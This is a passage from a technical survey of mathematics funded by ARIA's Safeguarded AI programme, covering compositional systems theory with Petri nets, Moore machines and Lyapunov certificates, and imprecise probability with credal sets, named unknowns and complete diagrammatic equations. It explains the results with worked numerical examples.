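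Engineers who draw block diagrams have long worked in roughly this way. At this stage, the theory mainly adds the idea that the wiring is a mathematical object of its own, separate from the components.

### Maps and the need for two kinds of arrow

A map from one system to another translates states in a way that respects how both systems change. Many seemingly unrelated ideas are maps. A simplification might send the charges of a thousand batteries to their total. An embedding places a small model inside a larger one. A trajectory is a map from a clock that sends each tick to the system's state at that moment. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, likens maps into a system to drawing a sample from a population, and maps out of a system to sorting people by age.

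Interactions and maps are both arrows, but an interaction builds a new system, while a map relates two existing ones. A double category keeps them separate by having two kinds of arrow between its objects, along with squares that describe how the two kinds fit together.

Corfield's introductory example has sets as objects, with functions as one kind of arrow and relations as the other. Suppose R(x, y) means that substation x supplies house y, and S(a, b) means that regions a and b are the same or share a border. Let f send each substation to its region, and let g do the same for houses. These four arrows form a square exactly when

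R(x, y) implies S(f(x), g(y)),

that is, when no substation supplies a house beyond a neighbouring region.

In a double category of systems, the maps are "tight" arrows and the interactions are "loose" ones. Tight arrows compose strictly, so (h ∘ g) ∘ f equals h ∘ (g ∘ f). Loose arrows satisfy this only up to isomorphism, because wiring three components together in two different orders may give results with the same structure but differently named parts.

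Squares that share a side join into a larger square, which can save a modeller a lot of work. Suppose a grid has ten substations with a thousand states each. The grid has 10³⁰ combined states, too many to compare one by one with a simplified grid. The modeller can instead check ten small maps, one from each substation to its simplified version, and check that the two wirings match. The squares then join into a map from the whole detailed grid to the whole simplified one.

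Earlier theories covered parts of this. Baez and colleagues allowed maps between systems, but only when the systems had identical interfaces. That excludes trajectories, since a clock doesn't have the inputs of a battery. Courser's thesis used double categories, but with systems as the loose arrows, so every system needed an input side and an output side, and the wiring was no longer represented separately.

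### The formal definition

Libkind and Myers define a module of systems as a "symmetric monoidal loose right module" over a symmetric monoidal double category. It consists of four things:

- a double category **I**, with interfaces as its objects, interface maps as its tight arrows, interactions as its loose arrows and maps of interactions as its squares;
- a category of systems and the maps between them;
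- a functor from that category to the tight part of **I**, which gives each system its interface and each system map the interface map that goes with it;
- an action of the loose part of **I** on the systems, which takes a system and an interaction and returns a system.

Write s·w for the result of applying the interaction w to the system s. The action has to satisfy

s·id ≅ s and (s·w)·v ≅ s·(w·v),

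where id is the wiring that changes nothing, and ≅ means "equal up to isomorphism". Multiplication of a vector by numbers follows similar laws, since doubling a vector and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Algebraists call a collection with such an action a module, and "right" means that the interactions act from the right. "Symmetric monoidal" means that systems, interfaces, interactions and maps all have a parallel product, in which the order of the components makes no real difference. Maps of interactions also act on maps of systems, which is what allows a modeller to combine the ten simplified substations.

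The same data fit into one larger double category with an extra object, •. A system on the interface i is then a loose arrow from • to i, and applying an interaction is ordinary composition of loose arrows. Myers's 2021 version instead assigned each interface its own collection of systems. According to *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, the single double category solved a technical problem about strictness in the older version.

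### Gluing an epidemic together

Libkind and Myers's first main example is the open Petri net. This is a Petri net with a finite set M of ports and a function from M to the net's places that gives the place each port exposes.

An interaction between open nets is a cospan of finite sets, M → J ← N, where the elements of J are junctions. The arrow from M attaches each inner port to a junction, and the arrow from N attaches each outer port to a junction. If two inner ports attach to the same junction, the places they expose merge into one.

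Take one net for infection and one for recovery:

S + I → 2I and I → R.

In an infection, a susceptible person (S) meets an infected person (I), and the result is two infected people. In a recovery, an infected person becomes a recovered person (R). The infection net exposes S and I, and the recovery net exposes I and R. Side by side they have four places, two of which hold infected people and have no connection with each other. The wiring has three junctions:

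infection's S ↦ s, infection's I ↦ i, recovery's I ↦ i, recovery's R ↦ r.

Both ports for infected people attach to i, so their places merge. The composite is the SIR model from epidemiology, with three places, S, I and R, and both transitions.

The nets in this example don't specify how fast their transitions fire. A common way to add rates is the law of mass action, under which a transition fires at a rate proportional to the product of the numbers in the places it draws from. Suppose there are 990 susceptible people and 10 infected ones, with an infection rate of 0.0003 and a recovery rate of 0.1 per day. The infection net adds 0.0003 × 990 × 10 = 2.97 infected people a day, and the recovery net removes 0.1 × 10 = 1. In the composite net, the number of infected people grows by 2.97 − 1 = 1.97 a day. The rates add because gluing merges places but leaves every transition unchanged. A modeller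 can glue the nets and then derive the equations, or derive each net's equations and add them at the shared place, and get the same result.

The composite's forecast isn't the sum of the parts' forecasts, even though its rates are the sum of theirs. In the composite, the number of infected people grows while 0.0003 × S is more than 0.1, or S is above about 333, and falls after that. Neither part has such a turning point, because the infection net never reduces the number of infected people and the recovery net never increases it.

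One of Libkind and Myers's examples maps the SIR net to a simpler net by sending both S and R to a single place, so that people who recover become susceptible again. Every event in the SIR net corresponds to an event in the simpler net, which also allows reinfection, so the map is a sound abstraction of the kind ARIA had asked for.

### Machines that send signals

Petri nets join by sharing places, but controllers and sensors mostly join by sending signals in one direction. Libkind and Myers's other main example, the Moore machine, covers this case. A Moore machine has a set of states S, a set of inputs A, a set of outputs O, and two functions:

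update: A × S → S and readout: S → O.

An interaction between machines is a lens, which also consists of two functions. One computes the outer outputs from the inner outputs. The other computes the inner inputs from the outer input and the inner outputs, because one component's output may be another's input.

For example, suppose a machine has states 0 and 1, flips when it receives a 1, stays put when it receives a 0, and outputs its state. One copy can hold the units digit of a binary number and another the twos digit. The units machine receives the outside input, the twos machine receives the output of the units machine, and the combined system outputs both digits. If the input is 1 at every step, the pair runs through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00.

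Libkind and Myers call the composite a counter modulo 4, but this is accurate only while the input stays at 1. If a 0 arrives when the pair reads 01, the units machine stays at 1 and still sends a 1 to the twos machine, so the reading jumps from 01 (one) to 11 (three). A counter that can pause needs slightly different wiring logic. The formula for composing lenses gives the correct behaviour either way, which is a reason to have a computer calculate it instead of trusting the name on a diagram.

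Suppose the wiring now hides the twos digit. With a constant input of 1, the output alternates between 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts at zero and one that starts at two both produce this output, so an observer at the interface can't tell which occurred. In the theory, these trajectories are two different maps from the clock to the machine that agree on the interface.

The same definition covers other kinds of machine if an update can return something other than the next state. If it returns a set of possible next states, the machine is nondeterministic. If it returns a probability distribution, the machine is a partially observed Markov process. If it returns a velocity, the machine is a set of differential equations with inputs. Libkind and Myers call all of these generalised Moore machines.

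### Combining safety proofs

Their paper left safety proofs to future work, and Capucci and Myers addressed them less than a year later in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). Few components are safe under every input. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, deals with this by giving each component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

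For a Moore machine with a chosen set of safe states, this means proving that any input satisfying the assumption takes a safe state to a safe state, and that every safe state produces an output satisfying the guarantee. Capucci and Myers observed that these two conditions have the same form as the machine's update and readout. A certified machine is itself a Moore machine, built from sets with a marked subset instead of plain sets. The existing theory of wiring therefore applies to certified machines with little change.

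The wiring needs a certificate too. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about outside inputs, must imply every component's assumption. The components' guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole system. Under Capucci and Myers's composition rule, a system is certified if its components and wiring are certified.

Suppose s and t are the frequency deviations in a northern and a southern region of a grid, in tenths of a hertz, and values from −1 to 1 are safe. At each step the north moves from s to 0.5s + a, where a is an outside disturbance. If a stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the north stays safe, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The south moves from t to 0.5t + 0.4s. If s stays between −1 and 1, the south stays safe, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The north guarantees the assumption about s, so both regions stay safe as long as the disturbance stays within its limits.

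This reasoning is sound even when components feed each other in a loop, because a Moore machine's output depends on its present state and not on its present input. The proof that each component stays safe at the next step relies on what the others guarantee at the present step, so it is not circular.

Capucci and Myers also prove a substitution rule. If a detailed system has a map to a simple one, and someone has certified the simple one, the certificate also holds for the detailed system. A proof about the total charge of a thousand batteries can then apply to a model that tracks each battery separately.

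Their main theorem gives both rules for a whole class of systems, so nobody has to prove them again for each kind of machine. It starts from a fibration, which here is a way of attaching properties to states and to changes of state so that the properties carry back along maps. Given a suitable fibration for one kind of generalised Moore machine, the certified machines of that kind form a fibration over the ordinary ones, and the two rules follow.

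### Lyapunov functions

The barrier certificate for the battery controller showed that a system stays inside a region. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down. It is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every path, much as the energy of a pendulum does under friction. An open system can't promise this, because its inputs may keep pushing it away. Capucci and Myers therefore use a condition with an allowance for the input:

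φ′ + κ(φ) ≤ α(a).

Here φ is the Lyapunov function, φ′ is its rate of change, κ(φ) is how fast it should decay, and α(a) is the allowance for the input a. A system that meets the condition stays close to rest if its input is small, and returns to rest if the input dies away. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. (Capucci and Myers work mostly with the local version, which covers only starting points and inputs within some range.)

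A small example shows how two such functions combine. Let

x′ = −2x + y and y′ = −2y + x.

For the part with state x, the value of y is an input. The function x² changes at the rate −4x² + 2xy, and 2xy is never more than x² + y², so

(x²)′ ≤ −3x² + y².

By the same argument, (y²)′ ≤ −3y² + x². Adding the two gives

(x² + y²)′ ≤ −2(x² + y²).

So x² + y² shrinks at least as fast as e⁻²ᵗ, and the whole system settles at zero. Each team could have proved its own inequality without seeing the other team's equation.

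But stable parts don't always make a stable whole. Suppose the coupling is stronger, with x′ = −2x + 3y and y′ = −2y + 3x. Each part is still stable by itself, with (x²)′ ≤ −x² + 3y² and (y²)′ ≤ −y² + 3x². Adding these inequalities gives only (x² + y²)′ ≤ 2(x² + y²), which allows growth. The whole system is in fact unstable, because if x and y start at the same nonzero value, both grow like eᵗ.

Capucci and Myers track this with what they call slack, the share of the decay that the wiring uses up. In the weakly coupled system, each part loses three units for every unit it receives, so the wiring uses up a third of the decay and leaves enough for the system to settle. In the strongly coupled system, the wiring would use up three times the available decay. Slacks add when wirings compose, so three layers of wiring that each use up 40 per cent would fail together, although each would pass alone.

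A failed check doesn't prove that a system is unstable, because the chosen functions may be unsuitable. The system x′ = −2x + 10y, y′ = −2y + 0.1x is stable, yet x² + y² initially rises from x = y = 1. Substituting z = 10y turns the equations into the weakly coupled example, so x² + 100y² works. The theory gives no method for finding the factor of 100.

The Lyapunov case, which the programme most wanted for physical systems, has the same general form as the others, but it falls outside Capucci and Myers's main theorem, so they had to construct it by hand. The theorem requires inequalities between functions to carry over to their rates of change, but a function that is always at least as large as another can still have a smaller rate of change. The theorem also doesn't allow for slack. Outside ARIA's teams, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) are also working on a categorical theory of stability.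 In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, they look for axioms that would cover Lyapunov functions and their many relatives, including barrier functions.

### What modellers still have to prove

When each type of model had its own formalism, mathematicians had to set up composition and its laws for each type, and again for any translation between two types. Libkind and Myers generate composition and its laws from recipes they call doctrines. One doctrine covers models that join by gluing, such as Petri nets, another covers models that share variables, as in mechanics, and a third covers generalised Moore machines. To get machines with random updates, for example, one supplies a way of combining two separate probability distributions into one distribution over pairs, and the laws of composition follow. A suitable translation between the inputs to a doctrine also gives a translation between the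 resulting kinds of system that respects composition.

It is less clear how much the word "doctrine" explains. In *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories*, a discussion that Corfield (2025) began on a category theory forum, the mathematician Mike Shulman wasn't sure what was "doctrinal" about these doctrines. Myers answered that the definition was a stepping stone to help organise the field, and that he didn't think it had quite "carved nature at its joints" yet. Corfield suggested that a tighter definition might show how to construct new doctrines. Myers thought new ones would already be fairly easy to produce, and sketched one for Petri nets whose tokens carry data. Such a doctrine would be useful to the programme, since a notebook from the research lab Ink & Switch uses nets of this general type to model a gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor plant.

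Joining models from different doctrines is a larger gap. ARIA wanted to do this, but a common definition for Petri nets and Moore machines doesn't by itself provide a way to connect a net to a machine. Baez said in the same discussion that his epidemic software can merge the infected population of one model with that of another, but his team also wants to feed an infection rate computed by one model into another as a parameter. Doing both requires shared places and one-way signals in the same diagram. Libkind had already published a way to combine them, which Baez found a bit ad hoc but a step in the right direction.

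Time is another difficulty. Despite its name, the theory uses modules instead of algebras for double operads, and Libkind and Myers only conjecture exactly how the two are related. In a Category Theory Zulip discussion in March 2026, a participant reported that modules work well when all components share a clock, while double operads suit systems whose components run on separate clocks. Systems of power grids, trucks and repair crews are often of the second kind.

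Some facts about a whole don't follow from the same facts about its parts. Corfield's example is reachability, meaning which states a system can get to. Suppose roads take trucks from a factory to a port and, on an island, from a dock to a shop, while a ferry takes trucks from the port to the dock. If a planner works out everywhere a truck can go by road from the factory, and then everywhere the ferry can take it from there, the truck gets only as far as the dock. It has to use the roads again to reach the shop. Combining the parts' answers once therefore gives some of the reachable places but not all. Category theorists describe this with lax functors, which preserve composition in one direction only, and the mismatch measures how much the combined answer misses. This mismatch is dangerous for a safety proof because the missing states could include the harmful ones.

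Simplified models raise a similar problem, because in the main examples a map between systems must match their dynamics exactly. Most simplified models of a real grid are only approximately right, so a modeller would need a separate error bound or a version of the theory whose maps allow error.

The people who build the models therefore still have to do the hardest work. They must choose where to divide a system, find a certificate for each part, and check that the wiring has enough slack. The framework lets different teams produce the pieces and ensures that they combine once they exist. This is useful for a grid with hundreds of components, though Capucci and Myers describe their paper as a study of the abstract algebra and leave practical implementations for later. In an August 2026 Topos Institute talk, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, Amitai Nachmany presented work on extending the theory with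 hyperdoctrines, category theory's version of predicate logic.

### The reference definition

Myers was originally meant to develop DOTS and to merge the formalisms of all the theory teams into one definition. After ARIA released most of those teams from the main project, Baez described a smaller plan in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026 on how the whole setup works. The setup had three parts: DOTS, a "categorical core" of software for programming with categorical concepts, and example applications such as coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data.

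No public copy of the thesis seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Topos Institute posted about new software and several pieces of mathematics in the months up to 24 September, but didn't announce the thesis in those posts. A long draft may exist, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Dalrymple, describes the programme's theory as a thesis of hundreds of pages. Without a published text, readers can't tell how much of ARIA's original list of models and certificates it covers, or whether it settles the problem of mixing shared places with one-way signals. Programmers and mathematicians outside the project have had to rely on the two papers and on Myers's older book manuscript and recorded lectures.

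## Categorical and imprecise probability, for combining chance with ignorance

Libkind and Myers's theory covers machines whose next state is random and machines whose next state is one of several possibilities with unknown odds. A model of a real power grid needs to handle both kinds of uncertainty at once, because forecasters can estimate the probability of a storm but not of sabotage, which nobody can estimate. ARIA funded work on imprecise probability because it puts bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour.

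*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg to show why one distribution isn't enough. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single distribution can justify this, since green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3 while adding up to 2/3. A credal set can justify it by fixing red at 1/3 and letting green range from 0 to 2/3, with blue taking the rest. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability then prefers red, at 1/3, to green or blue, each at 0.

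This is easy arithmetic for a single urn, but it becomes hard when modellers build a large system out of parts, because the right answer depends on who knew what when they chose.

### The coin and the saboteur

Suppose a grid operator inspects one of two power lines each night, chosen by a fair coin, and a saboteur damages one of the lines. If the saboteur can't see the coin, the inspection finds the damage with probability 1/2, even if he randomises his choice. If he damages the first line with probability q and the second otherwise, the chance that the operator inspects the damaged line is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

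If the saboteur sees the coin first, he can always damage the inspected line, always damage the other one, or mix the two, so the probability of detection can be anything from 0 to 1. A specification that requires at least 0.4 holds in one case and fails in the other.

Written as programs, the two cases might look like this:

s ← unknown; c ← coin; caught if s = c

c ← coin; s ← unknown; caught if s = c

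They have the same lines in a different order. In ordinary probability theory the order of two independent draws never matters, so a modeller used to it could easily miss the difference. The adversary can also be a scheduler, which decides which of several parallel processes runs next. *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) gives an example in which the scheduler can make a variable end up equal to 2 with any probability.

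### Why the usual rules conflict

A natural first attempt lets each program stand for a set of distributions, one for each way the unknowns could turn out. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) point out in *noDice* that if this is done naively, a chain of three steps can have two meanings, depending on which neighbouring pair is combined first.

For example, suppose a program flips a fair coin and forgets the result, and then an adversary chooses 0 or 1. If we combine the flip with the forgetting first, the coin has no effect, and the adversary just picks 0 or 1. If we combine the forgetting with the adversary's choice first, the calculation allows a separate choice for each side of the coin. The adversary could then pick 0 after heads and 1 after tails, which adds a third possibility, that the output is 1 with probability 1/2. The standard repair is to require the sets to be convex. Both calculations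 then give every probability from 0 to 1.

With convex sets, independent lines of a program still can't be swapped. An unknown's value is allowed to depend on everything above it in the program, so the order of the lines determines what each unknown can depend on. This works for a program that one person writes from top to bottom. But when two teams each build a component and place them side by side, neither component comes first, so the diagram has no definite meaning.

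It is tempting to just demand that order shouldn't matter. Write t + u for a fair coin flip between t and u, and t ⊕ u for a choice between them with unknown odds. Three rules look harmless: choosing between two copies of the same thing changes nothing, listing the options in the other order changes nothing, and the coin and the unknown can swap places. Together they give

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

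So complete ignorance becomes equivalent to a fair coin flip, and a system whose probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1 gets a probability of 1/2. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) describe earlier approaches as different ways of dropping some of these rules. Convex sets drop the rule about swapping. Indexed valuations drop both that rule and the rule that a coin flip between two copies of t is just t.

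### One unknown or two

Their main example uses three colours, but the same program can describe a power grid. A storm strikes the north or the south with equal probability, and the region it strikes loses power if its relay fails and keeps power if the relay works. Nobody can give a probability that the relays work.

If both regions use the same relay design, there is one unknown. Either there is no blackout or each region loses power with probability 1/2, or some mixture of the two, and in every case both regions run the same risk. If the regions use different designs, there are two unknowns, and the northern risk could be 1/2 while the southern risk is zero. If the specification allows the two risks to differ by at most 0.1, the grid with one design meets it, but the grid with two may not.

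Liell-Cock and Staton wanted a language with three ordinary editing rules:

- independent lines can swap places;
- a line whose result nobody uses can go;
- a line that opens both branches of an "if" can move in front of it.

Without further precautions, these rules prove that the two grids are the same. Starting with one design, we can swap the lines so that the storm comes first, then move the relay's line into both branches, one for each region. The program now has two lines about relays, and nothing in it records that they concern the same design. If we rename the southern one, add an unused line to each branch so that the branches match, and move both lines back out in front, we get the model with two designs.

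Applying the equation in reverse is worse, because a tool that simplified models by these rules could reduce a grid with two designs to a grid with one and then approve a system that violates its specification.

### Markov categories

The rules come from the definition of a Markov category, which describes in general terms what random processes have in common. A Markov category is a category whose arrows can run one after another or side by side, and whose objects each have a copy operation and a discard operation. Running a process and discarding its output must be the same as discarding its input. Liell-Cock and Staton trace the use of Markov categories as a foundation for probability to a 2020 paper by the mathematician Tobias Fritz.

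The standard example has finite sets as its objects and tables of probabilities as its arrows, so it includes the tables that linked weather, solar output and supply in the opening section. Discarding works because the probabilities in each column add up to 1. Copying a random result is different from running the process again. If you flip a fair coin once and copy the result, you get two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2. If you flip it twice, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. A process is defined as deterministic if running it once and copying the output gives the same probabilities as running it twice on the same input.

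A Markov category already has the first two editing rules. The third requires coproducts, which join the two branches of an "if" into a single arrow. Mathematicians call the category distributive when its coproducts fit well with the rest of its structure. A theorem proved from these axioms holds for every model of them, including models whose arrows aren't tables of probabilities.

### Naming the unknowns

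Liell-Cock and Staton keep all three rules by giving each unknown choice a name. A grid with one relay design uses the name *a* in both branches, while one with two designs uses *a* in one branch and *b* in the other. Renaming the variable that holds the result is still harmless, but changing *a* to *b* is not, so the false proof fails at that step.

Mathematically, a named unknown is an extra input. A component with input X, output Y and a set A of names is an ordinary table of probabilities from 2^A × X to Y, where 2^A is the set of all true-or-false settings of the names. The grid with two relay designs has two names and therefore four columns:

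| Outcome | Both relays work | Only north works | Only south works | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blackout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| North loses power | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| South loses power | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With one shared name, only the two outer columns remain. To get the credal set, one takes all mixtures of the columns.

The same approach works for the saboteur. If he can't see the coin, his choice needs only one name, and both of its columns give a detection probability of 1/2 whichever line of the program comes first. If he can see the coin, he needs two names, one for his choice after heads and one for his choice after tails. The four columns then give detection probabilities of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which cover the full range. The names now record who knows what, so the order of the lines doesn't need to.

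Each arrow is labelled with its set of names, called a grade, and the whole structure is a graded Markov category. When two components join in sequence or side by side, their sets of names combine without overlapping, so the modeller renames where two teams happened to use the same name.

One of the paper's two main theorems shows that, for any two components, composing them with names and then taking the credal set gives a set no larger than composing their credal sets, as the convex-set approach does. The second set can be larger because composing credal sets allows a new choice for every unknown after each earlier outcome. In the relay example, this produces all four columns even when there is only one design. Bounds that are too wide are safe, but they make a gatekeeper reject systems that meet the specification.

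### What the names cost

The other theorem is about whether the names can be forgotten after they have been used. Suppose one component fails with probability 0.2 if relay design a is sound and 0.7 if it is faulty. Another fails with probability 0.7 if a is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty. Taken alone, each has a failure probability between 0.2 and 0.7, so their credal sets are identical.

One of these components now goes in the north, and the south gets a component that fails with probability 0.1 if a is sound and 0.9 if it is faulty. The storm is equally likely to hit either region. With the first component in the north, the overall failure probability is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 if a is sound and (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 if it is faulty. With the second, it is 0.4 or 0.55. If a specification caps the failure probability at 0.6, only the grid with the second component is sure to meet it.

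Liell-Cock and Staton prove that, in general, any difference between two tables shows up in the credal set of some larger program. Treating more programs as equal would therefore either confuse different credal sets or break composition, so keeping all the rules requires the extra bookkeeping. For example, "a or b, with unknown odds" now equals "b or a" only if one explicitly flips the named choice. This requirement also prevents the collapse into a fair coin.

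The theory is also limited to finite sets of outcomes and to programs that make a bounded number of unknown choices. Each unknown can be drawn only once, so a program can't sample it repeatedly to learn its odds. (Kosoy's project, covered below, is about learning with credal sets.) The modeller also has to decide which unknowns are the same. If two relays are given one name but turn out to have unrelated faults, the bounds are too narrow and the guarantee is worthless. Using separate names when in doubt is the cautious choice, since it can only widen the set.

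Liell-Cock and Staton posted the paper in May 2024, before ARIA had signed any of the theory grants. But they list the programme as one of four sources of support, and they thank participants in ARIA's 2023 and 2024 workshops for discussions.

### Complete equations for probabilistic circuits

The editing rules let a modeller change a program without changing its meaning, but they can't turn it into every other program with the same meaning. That requires a complete set of equations, from which every true equality between programs follows. *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) gives such a set for programs with yes-or-no variables, fair or biased coins, and observations. Two of its four authors, Silva and Zanasi, went on to lead ARIA projects, but the August 2024 version lists no ARIA funding, so the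 paper is part of the groundwork for the grants rather than a result of them.

They draw programs as string diagrams. The boxes include the usual logic gates, a box that copies a wire, a box that discards one, and a coin for every bias p. Another box forces two wires to agree, which is how a program takes account of evidence. Many of the equations are familiar from logic, while others concern chance. For example, negating a coin of bias p gives a coin of bias 1 − p. Another equation changes the order of random choices. If a program flips a fair coin to decide between option C and a further draw, which picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, then A has probability 0.2, B has 0.3 and C has 0.5. The program gets the same probabilities if it first picks A with probability 0.2, and otherwise picks B with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 or else C.

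Piedeleu and colleagues prove completeness using a procedure that rewrites any circuit without observations into a normal form, which is in effect its table of probabilities. Two such circuits with the same table have the same normal form, so the equations can be used to rewrite one into the other. Circuits with observations need extra equations, which remove the agreement boxes one by one.

John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a coin of unknown bias is a good test of the equations. You toss the coin twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and start again if they agree. If heads has probability 0.7, then heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the result is fair. The equations turn the circuit for this method into a single fair coin for every bias strictly between 0 and 1.

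Observations also affect whether two components are equal. Suppose one component takes an input x, flips a fair coin, observes that at least one of x and the coin is true, and outputs "true". A second component ignores x and outputs "true". Both always give the same output, but the observation in the first is evidence about x. If x had a probability of 0.1 of being true beforehand, it has a probability of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, afterwards. The two components are therefore not equal under the equations, and a tool that swapped them would change the probabilities elsewhere in the model.

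Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, added Knightian choice. Their work is a result of the programme, the only funder they name. They draw an unknown as a box with an extra wire coming in from below. They need few equations beyond those for circuits without observations, and the main new one allows an unused unknown to be deleted. They prove that the enlarged set of equations is also complete, so any two diagrams with the same table for each setting of the unknowns can be proved equal.

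Sarkis and Zanasi's language gives up something different from Liell-Cock and Staton's. Its unknowns have no names, and each is new unless the program stores its result and reuses it. When the same line begins both branches of an "if", it can't in general be moved in front of the "if", because it counts as two unknowns in the branches but only one in front. Sarkis and Zanasi acknowledge that this makes the language less expressive. They can still model one relay design for both regions by drawing the unknown before the storm and passing the result to both branches.

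Two papers from 2026 continue the work on the equations. *Tapes as Stochastic Matrices of String Diagrams* gets a complete set for the same kind of circuit by adding one equation to the equations for logic gates and for a general layer of random choice. *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams*, which acknowledges ARIA's support, extends the method to circuits that may give no output (partiality), as ARIA had asked.

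Exact equality is a strict standard for models of the real world, and *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) relaxes it. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another, and the paper gives complete rules for deriving it from diagrams. This can be useful in a safety argument because, by a standard inequality, if the relative entropy between two models is at most 0.0002, no event's probability differs between them by more than 0.01.

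According to ARIA, Sobocinski's project in Tallinn also aimed to combine Markov categories with diagrams for first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists", so that engineers could draw a specification in the same style as the model.

Complete equations guarantee that a proof exists, but the proof may be very long. The normal form has an entry for every combination of inputs, and 30 yes-or-no sensors have more than a billion combinations. Completeness is useful in practice because a search program or an AI looking for a short proof has every rule it needs.

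### Random functions

All the examples so far have finitely many outcomes. Suppose instead that a forecaster expects demand to rise by k gigawatts for every degree the temperature falls, and thinks k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the temperature falls by five degrees, the rise exceeds 8 gigawatts when k is above 1.6, which has probability 0.2. The random outcome here is a function from temperatures to demand, and a program may pass that function to another program. Programs that take or return functions are called higher-order.

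Standard probability theory has no general way to treat functions as outcomes. The theory begins by specifying which sets of outcomes have a probability. *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018) cites a result that Robert Aumann published in 1961, which implies that no choice of these sets for the functions on the real numbers lets one always draw a function and a number at random and evaluate the function at that number.

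Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, solved this with quasi-Borel spaces. Instead of specifying which sets have a probability, a quasi-Borel space specifies which ways of producing a random element are legitimate. Imagine that all randomness comes from a real number r, the seed. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from seeds to elements of X, and the collection has to satisfy three conditions, which *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) sets out in full:

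- ignoring the seed and always returning the same element is legitimate;
- transforming the seed by an ordinary measurable function before using it is legitimate;
- using the seed to decide which of a countable list of legitimate functions to apply to it is legitimate.

In the demand example, a seed r between 0 and 1 produces the function that multiplies the fall in temperature by 2r. In general, a way of producing functions from seeds counts as legitimate if the program that takes a seed and an input together and returns the function's value is itself well behaved. The main result is that the functions between any two quasi-Borel spaces then form a quasi-Borel space, as do the probability distributions on any quasi-Borel space. Heunen and colleagues used this to give a precise meaning to Bayesian regression, which starts from a distribution over functions and updates it on data. *Probabilistic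 Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) explains that quasi-Borel spaces agree with standard probability theory on ordinary spaces such as the real numbers.

These theorems predate the ARIA grants by seven years, and *Formal verification of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) had already built verification methods on them. ARIA paid Kammar's team for the next step, a language that is based on quasi-Borel spaces and that a computer can type-check and store in versions. The team was also meant to connect this language with other projects' formalisms, including imprecise probability.

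The two theories look compatible. In one, a random quantity is a function of a hidden seed, and in the other, an uncertain quantity depends on the settings of named unknowns. A function of both the seed and the settings would cover chance and ignorance together. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest this combination as a promising way to add function spaces to their language, but leave it for later work.

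### Computing the bounds

Their 2024 paper also left open how to calculate anything with a program that mixes chance and ignorance. Liell-Cock and Staton answered this for programs with finitely many outcomes in 2026, with ARIA again among the funders. Their library, about 1,200 lines in the programming language Haskell, translates a program into a binary decision diagram, a compact flow chart of yes-or-no questions that existing tools use for probability. The translation barely has to change to handle ignorance, because a named unknown becomes the same kind of question as a coin, with the odds left blank instead of known.

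The names are part of a program's type, and Haskell checks them before the program runs. If two components that run one after the other use the same name, the compiler reports a duplicate and rejects the program. The modeller then has to decide whether the unknowns are the same, instead of correlating them by accident. The compiler also rejects any attempt to calculate a single probability for a program that still contains unknowns, so a modeller can't forget about one and report a precise figure.

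The most reliable of the library's three methods tries every combination of the unknowns' lowest and highest values. For a robot that makes two moves, each with a 0.6 to 0.9 probability of success, it gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 of reaching the goal. The number of combinations doubles with each unknown, so 20 unknowns need about a million runs. Exact bounds probably can't be computed quickly in general, because the task belongs to a class of counting problems (#P-hard) for which nobody knows a fast method.

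Interval arithmetic needs only one pass. It replaces every blank with the range from 0 to 1 and calculates with ranges throughout. The answer always contains the true range but can be much too wide, because the method treats each appearance of the same unknown as if it could vary independently. For example, if a northern blackout scores 10 and a southern one scores −10, the expected score with a single relay design is exactly 0, but interval arithmetic returns −5 to 5.

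The remaining method searches for the worst case by gradient descent, adjusting the unknowns in small steps that make the result worse. The search can stop before it reaches the worst case. In Liell-Cock and Staton's example, a robot has two moves to cross a road, and scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for ending in the middle. Each move goes forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays put or perhaps goes back. Liell-Cock and Staton report a worst expected score of 4.5. But if both moves go forward with probability 0.5 and the robot never goes back, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and ends in the middle with probability 0.5, for an expected score of 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. So 4.5 can't be the minimum for the numbers they print, and a gatekeeper shouldn't approve a system just because such a search found nothing bad.

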